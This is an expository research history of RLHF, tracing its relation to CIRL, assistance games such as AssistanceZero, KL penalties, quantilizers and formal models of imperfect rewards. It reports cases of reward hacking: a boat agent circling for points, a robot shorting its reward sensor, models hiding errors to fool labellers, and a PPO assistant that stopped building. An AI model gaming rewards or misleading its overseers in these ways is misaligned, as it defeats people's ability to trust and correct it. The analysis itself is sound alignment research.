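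The two lines of work are less separate than the methods sections suggest, because they are connected through two researchers. Fern and Tadepalli, who helped devise the comparison method, also co-wrote a 2014 model of a helper that must work out a person's hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe that model as a special case of CIRL that differs in treating the person as part of the environment, which leaves the person no reason to teach the helper.

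### What the RLHF papers took from CIRL

Christiano and colleagues cite CIRL once, near the end of their related work, where they write that their method could also be seen as an instance of the framework in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The algorithm, the choice of comparisons and the evaluation make no reference to CIRL, and none of the experiments depends on it. When the introduction raises the worry about misaligned objectives, it cites other works, including a *Scientific American* article by Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's creators.

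Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed scaling up reward modelling by using trained agents to help people evaluate harder tasks in their research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. For instance, a user judging a fantasy novel might rely on other agents to summarize the plot and check the prose. They described CIRL as a formal model of reward modelling and gave it a subsection among the alternatives to their approach.

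They objected to CIRL on practical grounds. It requires a prior over reward functions, so a designer who could not specify a reward must now specify a distribution over rewards. Its optimal solution also depends on the human following a prescribed strategy. The most efficient strategy might be for the human to transmit $\theta$ to the robot immediately, but people have only partial access to their own preferences, and anyone who could transmit $\theta$ could have programmed the reward directly.

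Leike and colleagues credited CIRL with two insights that also motivated their agenda: that an agent can usefully optimize a reward nobody observes directly, and that communicating intentions efficiently is a central problem. They did not adopt CIRL's game or its theorems. They also proposed that reward models should express uncertainty, so that an agent could ask about informative cases or defer to a person when unsure. This is similar in spirit to CIRL, although the work they cite for it comes from active learning and from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

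*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which added demonstrations to the comparisons, did not follow CIRL's lesson about teaching either. Its demonstrations are recordings of a person playing the game, available before training starts. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* notes, the method assumes that human play is always preferable to the agent's. This is a reasonable shortcut in Atari, but it is close to the expert assumption that the office-supplies example was meant to undermine.

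When Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, they credited the 2017 paper for the use of comparisons, and research on dialogue and music generation for the KL penalty (see "KL penalties and quantilizers"). Their methods section does not model the human as a player or include a belief about a hidden parameter. Matching a positive or descriptive writing style needed only 5,000 comparisons, and the results were the same whether people kept judging new outputs during training or judged only samples from the original model. Summarization used 60,000 comparisons and benefited from judgements of new outputs. But the team found continuous collection so hard to debug and monitor for quality that they recommended gathering judgements in batches and keeping the reward model frozen between them.

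The full sequence of training stages was in place by the time of InstructGPT in 2022. A citation of CIRL in a paper that late could reflect interest in the theory, but the method was already available to adopt from earlier work.

### What RLHF leaves out

In standard RLHF the human is a source of labels. The Bradley-Terry formula describes how a labeller chooses between two outputs, with some noise, and it stays the same whatever the model does. In this picture, the labeller never picks an answer to teach the model. The labeller also usually isn't the person the finished assistant will serve, whereas the human in CIRL is both teacher and beneficiary.

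The assistant also has no belief about what its user wants. Its training treats one reward model's scores as the objective. The 2017 system represented a little uncertainty about the reward, because it trained three reward predictors and sent people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. But the agent trained on the average of the three, and in some tasks choosing clips by disagreement worked less well than choosing them at random.

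RLHF does not in itself give the policy a reason to seek information. Suppose a user asks for a summary without saying whether it is for a child or a specialist, and the two are equally likely. The right version has a value of 1, the wrong one has a value of 0, and the delay from asking subtracts 0.1. Guessing yields 0.5 on average and asking first yields 0.9, so an assistant that optimizes the whole conversation would ask. In single-reply RLHF, a labeller compares the question "Who is it for?" with a finished summary and may well prefer the summary. Labellers could learn to prefer good questions, and the model would then ask more of them, but it would do so because questions score well, without calculating how useful the answer would be.

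The missing uncertainty also matters for shutdown. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to defer to the person because it is uncertain what they want ("Shutdown models and shutdown tests on language models"). A policy trained on a fixed reward model doesn't have this uncertainty, so it lacks this reason to defer.

### Whether RLHF is a special case of an assistance game

Researchers now often call games of this kind, including CIRL and the 2014 hidden-goal model, *assistance games*. The argument that RLHF is a limiting form of an assistance game is quite good mathematically. In this version of CIRL, the human only compares pairs of outputs, according to a fixed formula, and the game has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase that provides no further information. CIRL's second theorem then applies, so in deployment the robot should act on the average of the rewards it still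 considers possible. A single well-trained reward model might approximate that average. The robot loses nothing here by discarding its uncertainty, because it will never get another chance to reduce it.

The simplification should therefore hurt when the conversation continues and the user can answer questions, because there is more to learn and the average is no longer enough. It should do little harm in a system that writes a summary in one reply, but more in an agent that works on somebody's files for a day.

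Assistance games also differ from RLHF in a way that remains even when the human's actions are restricted. In an assistance game the payoff depends on $\theta$ and human feedback is only evidence about $\theta$, whereas in RLHF the feedback defines the reward. If a coding assistant hides an error message and the labeller therefore rates the result highly, the reward model learns to favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues studied RLHF under this kind of partial observability in 2024, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites that work for the claim that annotators can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful actions. An assistance game in principle removes the incentive to fool the human, since doing so does not change $\theta$. But this advantage depends on having a good model of the human, because the robot must still infer $\theta$ from what the human does. If it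 wrongly assumes that the human saw the error, it can reach the same bad conclusion.

None of this shows that RLHF came from CIRL. The 2016 CIRL paper derives classic inverse reinforcement learning as the robot's best reply to an expert demonstrator, but that method dates from 2000, so it can't have come from CIRL. A general framework will contain many earlier and independent methods as special cases, and it can be useful for comparing them without having inspired any. The published evidence on RLHF favours a separate origin, because its authors named the papers whose approach they followed, and those papers came out before CIRL. This evidence doesn't cover private motives. Christiano's own account of why he worked on RLHF is in "Formal results that experiments rarely used, and the proposed reasons".

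### Assistance games in Minecraft

A smaller group of researchers kept working with the game itself. In 2020, Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning. As Laidlaw and colleagues recount, they showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore be used, at least in principle. Most experiments stayed tiny, with about ten or fewer possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons on a small grid.

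Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Anca Dragan from the CIRL paper, tried to scale this up. In their benchmark, a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human can see the goal. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, although most actions are invalid at any given moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

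The paper bases its game on CIRL. It uses the same elements, with $\theta$ representing the finished house, and cites the 2016 result about optimal human policies to justify simplifying its model of the human.

At first, an assistant trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to stop building to avoid the losses. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could encourage it to keep the human from building anything.

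The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the human's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the system that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the rules of the game and a way to tell who is winning. An assistant doesn't know the goal or what the human will do next, so AssistanceZero trains the network to predict both. The network estimates which block probably belongs at each position on the grid, and the search uses these estimates to decide which actions are worth taking.

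Training also needs a simulated human, and the team compared eight models for this role. Those trained only to score well built far too fast and predicted real players' actions badly. Imitation models, trained on recordings of five people over 18 sessions, predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The best compromise was piKL, which used search to improve on an imitation model while staying close to human habits.

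| Simulated human | Assistant | Goal completed | Human's building actions | Share of goal built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation model | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation model | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation model | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Pretrained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
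| piKL | Pretrained, then supervised on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero performed equally well with search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO came from how it learned, not from extra computation during play.

The team then tested the assistants with real players. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the supervised assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they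 had removed one or two.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat RLHF, because the comparison didn't include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally involves one agent and compares single replies, and that people would struggle to say whether one step left was more helpful than one step up. The supervised baseline stands in for the first stage of RLHF, and it was trained on only about nine recorded sessions of the expert helper. AssistanceZero learned from much richer information, since the simulator contained the finished house and could score every block exactly.

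The lack of that last advantage is the main obstacle to using the method for chat assistants, because chat has no equivalent of the finished house. The researchers suggest treating each message as an action and a written description of a task as $\theta$. One language model would play the user, and another, which could read the description, would judge the outcome. For programming, hidden test cases could judge the outcome, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed. Such tests might work well, but a language model's verdict on an essay is another proxy reward, and training can exploit it as it exploits a reward model ("Formal accounts of imperfect rewards, and experiments on reward hacking").

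### Grades

Mainstream reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed independently of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). RLHF resembles a restricted version of the CIRL game, but its algorithm and its way of asking for comparisons came from papers published between 2012 and 2014. The 2018 reward modelling agenda took two motivating ideas from CIRL but did not use its mathematics. CIRL was used directly in experiments on assistance games, of which AssistanceZero is a substantial example.

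Later work used inverse reward design directly, but only in a narrow area. The 2018 papers on robot rewards, which its lead author co-wrote, reused its definition and inference method. It cannot have shaped the 2017 comparison method, which appeared several months earlier. The later RLHF pipeline has no step that treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one.

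## KL penalties and quantilizers

When OpenAI researchers trained language models on human preferences in 2019, they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to keep each model close to the one it started from. Four years earlier, Jessica Taylor of MIRI had described the quantilizer, an agent that stays close to a distribution of ordinary actions. Both designs address the problem that optimizing an imperfect score can make it a poor measure of what it was meant to track. The OpenAI researchers could have borrowed from Taylor's work. Evidence of whether they did would come from their references, the reasons they gave, and how closely the mathematics matches.

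### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a utility function and a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability in $\gamma$, and draws at random from what remains:

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

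An action on the boundary of the top $q$ fraction gets only as much probability as fits within that fraction. With $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. One way to reduce cancer rates is to increase the rate of some other terminal illness, and a badly specified utility function might score this plan very highly. A maximizer would then choose the plan, but a quantilizer would rarely do so, provided the base distribution assigns the plan a very low probability.

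The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost that the designers left out of the utility function. No action has more than $1/q$ times its base probability, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

If ordinary actions cause an average of \$1 of unnoticed harm, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an average of at most \$10. The proof requires only that the harm is never negative, so the designers don't need to know what the harm is.

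Taylor also proved that no strategy does better than a quantilizer if it must satisfy the $1/q$ bound for every possible non-negative cost. One such cost is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, so the bound limits that action's probability to $1/q$ times its base probability. The same limit applies to every action. An agent therefore does best by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply: quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more so than the general advice to stay near a safe policy.

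The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. It also offers little protection when ordinary actions have very large good and bad effects that roughly cancel, because it bounds only the bad effects. A quantilizer might multiply those by $1/q$ and lose the benefits that offset them.

Repeated choices are also a problem, and an important one for language models. Suppose a model writes 24 tokens and quantilizes each token separately with $q = 0.5$. The probability of each token at most doubles, but the probability of a particular 24-token text can rise by a factor of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Quantilizing whole texts would limit the factor to 2. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions by assuming that each step causes harm independently of the others, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. The assumption fails for harms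 that depend on the whole sequence, such as a working piece of malicious code.

### The control theory behind the penalty

The KL penalty is older than the quantilizer. It was already used in *KL control*, a branch of stochastic optimal control, which studies how to steer systems subject to random disturbances. In KL control, the controller maximizes a task reward minus a penalty for diverging from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2007 paper by Emanuel Todorov and 2012 papers by groups led by Hilbert Kappen and Konrad Rawlik. Todorov's interest was largely computational. If the penalty on control is a KL divergence, a change of variables makes the equation for the best policy linear, and so much easier to solve.

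Researchers in this tradition used the KL divergence for several purposes. Rawlik's method used the policy from the previous round of training as the prior, to keep each update small. A 2015 method by Roy Fox and colleagues penalized departures from a uniform policy, to counter a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Neither method used the divergence to address harms that the reward leaves out.

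*Sequence Tutor*, which first circulated in 2016, applied KL control to networks that write sequences. Jaques and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. It tended to repeat notes and wander, so they tuned it with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on rules of composition. Their objective for a sequence $\tau$ was

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

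where $p$ is the original network and $q$ the tuned one. Multiplying by $c$ gives the objective later used in RLHF, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$.

Excessively repeated notes fell from 63% of the total to almost none, and listeners significantly preferred the tuned melodies. A model trained on the composition rules alone, with no pull towards the original network, forgot nearly everything about real songs. The original network gave that model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, as expected from random choices among the 38 available actions.

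Jaques and colleagues gave a reason similar to Taylor's for staying close to the original model. They wrote that designers often can't fully trust hand-made rewards, and that their own rules were an incomplete measure of a good melody. They also wanted the outputs to stay varied. But they took the objective from the control literature and did not cite quantilizers.

The protection was limited in their second experiment. They trained a network to write drug-like molecules as strings of characters, but it could exploit the reward by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or by writing long chains of carbon. They added explicit penalties for very short strings and long runs of carbon, but the tuned model still favoured overly simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the original network. The average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, while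 the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to two papers by Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, *Sequence Tutor* and a 2019 paper on dialogue. Ziegler's team gave three reasons for using it. First, it acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding variety. Second, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. Third, it is part of the task definition in the writing-style tasks, because labellers judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

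That last reason mattered a lot in practice. When the team trained a model for positive sentiment with no penalty, the model produced ungrammatical strings of cheerful words. In the human-judged experiments, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptive writing.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues credited the 2019 dialogue paper for the penalty and kept two of the earlier reasons for using it: it keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to those the reward model was trained on. They did not need the penalty to define the task, because their labellers judged the whole summary.

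Neither OpenAI paper cites Taylor. Keeping the policy where the reward model is valid is close to her concern, but the remedy differs. If the reward model was not trained on certain outputs, researchers can collect judgements on those outputs and retrain it, and both teams did collect new judgements as their policies changed. A quantilizer is for cases where nobody can identify the harm that the objective leaves out, so retraining could not reliably correct the omission.

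Paul Christiano, a co-author of both papers, may well have known Taylor's result on quantilizers even though neither paper cites it, since he was discussing related ideas with alignment theorists in 2015. But the teams named another source for the penalty. That source contains the same formula and draws on work older than the quantilizer, so no step in this history depends on Taylor's paper.

### One formula has a ceiling

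The mathematics points the same way. Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the policy that maximizes the penalized reward for a prompt $x$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

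The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

A quantilizer multiplies the base probability of each output by either 0 or $1/q$, while the KL-penalized optimum multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which has no preset upper limit. If the rewards all lie within a range of width $R$, the multiplier can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, but this bound is usually very large. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their main runs, so a one-point difference in reward changes the relative odds of two summaries by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

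A fair comparison gives both policies the same divergence from the base distribution. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ gives every action it keeps 100 times its base probability, so its divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Under this quantilizer, an event with a base probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in ten thousand.

Now let another policy spend the same 4.6 nats on that single event, raising its probability to $p$ and scaling everything else down evenly. Its divergence is

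$$p \ln\frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}.$$

At $p = 0.38$ the first term is 4.88 and the second is $-0.30$, so their sum is about 4.58, just within the budget. The event's probability has risen from one in a million to about 38%.

This is also exactly the KL-penalized optimum for a simple reward that gives every output the same score except the rare event, which scores about $13.3\beta$ more. With $\beta = 0.05$, the bonus is 0.67 points. On the reward model's scale, a lead of that size means a labeller would prefer the output about two times in three. A learned reward could plausibly be wrong by that much on unfamiliar text.

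Training is less worrying in practice than the optimum suggests, because it can reinforce only outputs that the policy tries. In a run of a million episodes, such as that of Stiennon and colleagues, an output with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once unless training changed its probability. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with a simulated labeller, in which they estimated the optimum by sampling from the original model and reweighting the samples by the exponential. After two million episodes, the trained policy was still well short of this optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap, so this protection partly depends on stopping early. Leo Gao and colleagues later found that the penalty acted much like early stopping ("Formal accounts of imperfect rewards, and experiments on reward hacking").

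A quantilizer's bound can also be too loose to prevent bad outputs. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only those, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats, the team's target for sentiment, would allow any category of output to become up to about 22,000 times more likely. Explicit text probably makes up more than one in 22,000 outputs from a model trained on novels, so the bound would have permitted the same result.

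### Best-of-n sampling

One common practice does have a guarantee of Taylor's form. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Whatever the scores are, the cost of the chosen answer is no more than the total cost of all $n$ answers, and the expected total is $n$ times the cost of one. For any non-negative cost $c$, therefore,

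$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of } n}[c] \;\le\; n\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

Best-of-100 sampling has the same bound as a 0.01-quantilizer, though it isn't one. If the base model's answers are ranked from 0 to 1 by score, with no ties, the quantilizer draws evenly from ranks between 0.99 and 1, which average 0.995. The best of 100 answers has a lower average rank, 100/101 or about 0.990, because sometimes none of the 100 ranks above 0.99. The KL divergence of best-of-100 sampling from the base model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ with $n = 100$, or about 3.6 nats.

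| Policy | Multiplier on base probability | Divergence from base | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0 or 100 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 100 | At most 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL-penalized optimum | Proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ | Set to 4.6 nats | About 38% |

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to compare metrics because it lets researchers increase optimization without training anything. When they chose summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they chose by a reward model. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the rise in hidden costs to $n$-fold but still allows summaries to get considerably worse.

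The connection also bears on whether anyone could build a quantilizer. A writer for Forethought's newsletter told a reader that training one was an open problem. Commenters on *Explained simply: quantilizers* thought it would be easy. They suggested starting with a trusted policy, scoring samples with a reward model to estimate the cut-off, and rejecting any sample below it. One of them said best-of-n was simpler and almost as good.

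Rejection sampling is a practical way to implement a quantilizer when $q$ is 0.01, because each acceptable answer takes about 100 attempts. When $q$ is one in a million, which is where a strong optimizer would be most useful, each answer takes about a million attempts, and the method becomes impractical. Training a network to produce the top answers directly would avoid this sampling, but ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not enforce the quantilizer's cap, which prevents any answer from becoming more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

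### The penalty as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley explained the penalty without using the quantilizer. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the reference model acts as the prior and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence. Combining them gives the posterior, which is the optimum $\pi^*$.

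In the beach-date example, the prior odds favoured the plain summary 9 to 1. With $\beta$ at about 0.46, the gushing summary's extra point counts as evidence of about 9 to 1 ($e^{1/0.46}$) in its favour, so the posterior odds are about even.

On this view, the KL penalty makes the objective a whole distribution of good answers, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to approximate that distribution. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always writes the same top-scoring answer, which makes it a poor language model even if the reward is perfect. This view explains the entropy bonus that both OpenAI teams mentioned. It doesn't establish that the evidence is good, and if the reward model is wrong, the posterior will be wrong too.

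The interpretation also fits the penalty's origins, since the 2012 papers by Kappen's and Rawlik's groups already treated control as an inference problem. The exponential formula also has a major practical use in direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation depends on the formula, and no step in the method uses a $1/q$ cap.

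### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger. They wrote the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, as with many financial returns. It is *light-tailed* if the chance falls at least exponentially fast, as with a normal distribution.

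Their first theorem says that for a heavy-tailed distribution, one can raise the average as high as one likes at a KL cost as close to zero as one likes. The proof moves a probability of $c/t$ onto values above $t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average, however large $t$ is, while the KL cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}.$$

If the chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$ and $c$ is 10, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.0003 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the chance is $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases. Under a light tail, extreme values are so rare that the penalty for making them more likely keeps pace with the gain.

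Kwa and colleagues extended the theorem to language models, treated as policies that add one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true value stays about the same as the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Here "catastrophic" means that the optimization achieves nothing, not that the outputs cause great harm, which was Taylor's concern.

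If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit.

Two further theorems concern an optimizer that conditions on the reward being above a threshold, which is almost exactly a quantilizer. If 1% of the base model's outputs score above the threshold, then sampling from the base model and keeping only those outputs is 0.01-quantilization. Kwa and colleagues note that this conditioning could model an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions, but they do not cite Taylor. They show that heavy-tailed errors defeat this method too. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the outputs above it score that high because of a huge error, and the average true value of those outputs falls back to that of the base model. The $1/q$ guarantee still holds, but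 it only limits hidden costs and does not ensure that a high reward reflects high true value.

The team then measured two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 30,000 random token sequences, the smaller model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. On 16,000 more realistic texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's rewards looked approximately normal. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain only a few hundredths of a point in average reward.

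This is decent evidence that those reward models were not heavy-tailed in the relevant sense, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. It also measured the total reward and not the error, which nobody can observe directly. A light-tailed total makes a light-tailed error likely but does not prove it.

When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. This seems to conflict with the positive result, which suggests that optimizing a reward model harder should keep helping if its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution and the reward is unbiased at every value, but its errors are large for mediocre outputs and zero for outstanding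 ones. Nearly all the highest-scoring outputs are then mediocre ones with large positive errors.

They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce other errors. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Other researchers have replaced the KL term with a chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily (see "Formal accounts of imperfect rewards, and experiments on reward hacking").

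### Recipes that drop the penalty

Developers have treated the penalty as optional when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek kept a KL term in the published objective for its R1 model in January 2025. Two months later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of their DAPO recipe, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Mistral removed it from the recipe for its Magistral models in June 2025. Its researchers added that keeping a second copy of the model to compute the penalty was not worth the computing resources.

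Dropping the penalty makes sense given OpenAI's original reasons for it. A program that checks a numerical answer doesn't become unreliable when the reasoning looks unfamiliar, so there is less need to stay near old data. Taylor's reason for staying near it would still apply, because a coding model might pass every test by recognizing the test cases, and the $1/q$ bound covers that kind of unlisted harm. Developers may have weighed that risk and decided that the penalty wasn't worth keeping. Still, the published arguments for dropping it concern exploration and compute, which suggests that few people thought of it as a limit on unlisted harm.

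### Grades

We grade the link between quantilizers and the KL penalty as independent arrival, because the penalty came from KL control by way of *Sequence Tutor*. The penalty also uses a different formula from the quantilizer and lacks its distinctive guarantee.

The quantilizer later helped explain the KL penalty, on a small scale. Its theorem shows exactly what a KL budget fails to rule out, and it explains a useful property of best-of-n sampling, which practitioners adopted for its simplicity. Most of this analysis has taken place in online discussions. Korbak's group relied on Bayesian inference, and Kwa and colleagues studied something very close to a quantilizer without using Taylor's result. Quantilization has had a little direct use elsewhere. In 2017, for example, Tom Everitt and colleagues used it in a theory of agents with corrupted reward signals and tested it in small simulated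 worlds.

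## Formal accounts of imperfect rewards, and experiments on reward hacking

In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it earned a high score while losing every race.

The four early formal accounts of imperfect rewards cover corrupted reward channels, omitted attributes, Goodhart effects and causal diagrams of tampering. All four came after the CoastRunners experiment, in which a boat-racing agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, so researchers didn't need a theorem to learn that reward hacking happens. They could still have used mathematics to work out when to expect it, how bad it would get or how to prevent it.

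### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, used the boat as their first example. Their second is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. To model both, they added one element to the Markov decision process, a corruption function $C_s$ that turns the true reward in state $s$ into the reward the agent observes:

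$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big).$$

In most states the true and observed rewards are equal. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

If every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$. The corruption function hides the change, so the agent sees the same thing in both worlds and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. The robot can't tell which reading is false, the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

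The second negative result holds even when only a few states can be corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward has no incentive to inflate the observed reward. But with 100 risky states and two possible corruptions, it can still have an average regret of 0.99 out of 1, the same as an agent that maximizes the observed reward. It settles on the state that looks best, which in some environments is the corrupt one.

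In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a falsely high reading against. With *decoupled* feedback, the agent can learn about a state from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the whole true reward function as long as it can observe each state's reward from a guaranteed safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, so observing from three states is enough when one state may be corrupt.

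Everitt and colleagues showed that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not always meet this condition, because a person's actions mainly give information about nearby states. They turned to quantilizers for agents without richer feedback. A quantilizer's regret stays below about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is otherwise easy.

### Rewards that leave something out

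Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 theorem concerns a different fault, in which the reward channel works everywhere but the reward counts only some of the attributes that people value. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarizes the intuition that once resources are in optimal use, leaving some preferences out of the goal can be catastrophic.

An invented example shows the mechanism. An office can divide 10 units of effort between speed, $a$, and accuracy, $b$, and the true value of its work is $\ln a + \ln b$. The proxy reward counts only speed. The office starts with $a = 1$, $b = 5$ and 4 units idle, for a true value of 1.6. The optimizer first puts the idle effort into speed, which raises $a$ to 5 and doubles the true value to 3.2. It can then increase speed only by taking effort from accuracy. The true value drops to 2.2 at $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, and to slightly below zero at $a = 9.9$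 and $b = 0.1$. The proxy keeps rising as $b$ approaches zero, while the true value falls without limit.

The general theorem similarly requires that each extra unit of an attribute add less value than the last, and that each further increase in one attribute require giving up more of the others. Under these conditions, optimizing a proxy that omits attributes can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The paper also examined remedies, including letting people update the proxy over time. In the office example, they would add accuracy to the proxy before the optimizer had sacrificed all of it.

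### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

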